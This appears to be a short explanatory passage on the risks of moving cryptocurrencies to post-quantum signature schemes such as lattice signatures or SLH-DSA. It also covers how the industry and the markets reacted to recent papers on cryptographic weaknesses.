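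Choosing the wrong signature scheme would hurt a cryptocurrency more than a website, whose operator can install a new key overnight. In most cryptocurrencies, each owner has to sign a payment that moves the coins to a new kind of address, and owners who have died or lost their keys can't do so. If a project moved everyone to lattice signatures and later had to abandon them, it would have to repeat the migration. SLH-DSA avoids that risk but takes about 81 times as much space as the signatures in use now. A lattice scheme is still a reasonable choice, because owners who move their coins before an attack becomes practical lose nothing.

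Charles Hoskinson's hash of the paper's title was the best-known reaction from the cryptocurrency business, but it didn't show what he thought Cardano should do about the results. Coin prices are also a poor guide to what investors thought of the papers, because investors heard the RSA rumour, the lattice results and the US agencies' warning all within six days. Coin owners can't tell from the companies' statements about the December weaknesses whether the signatures they use are affected.
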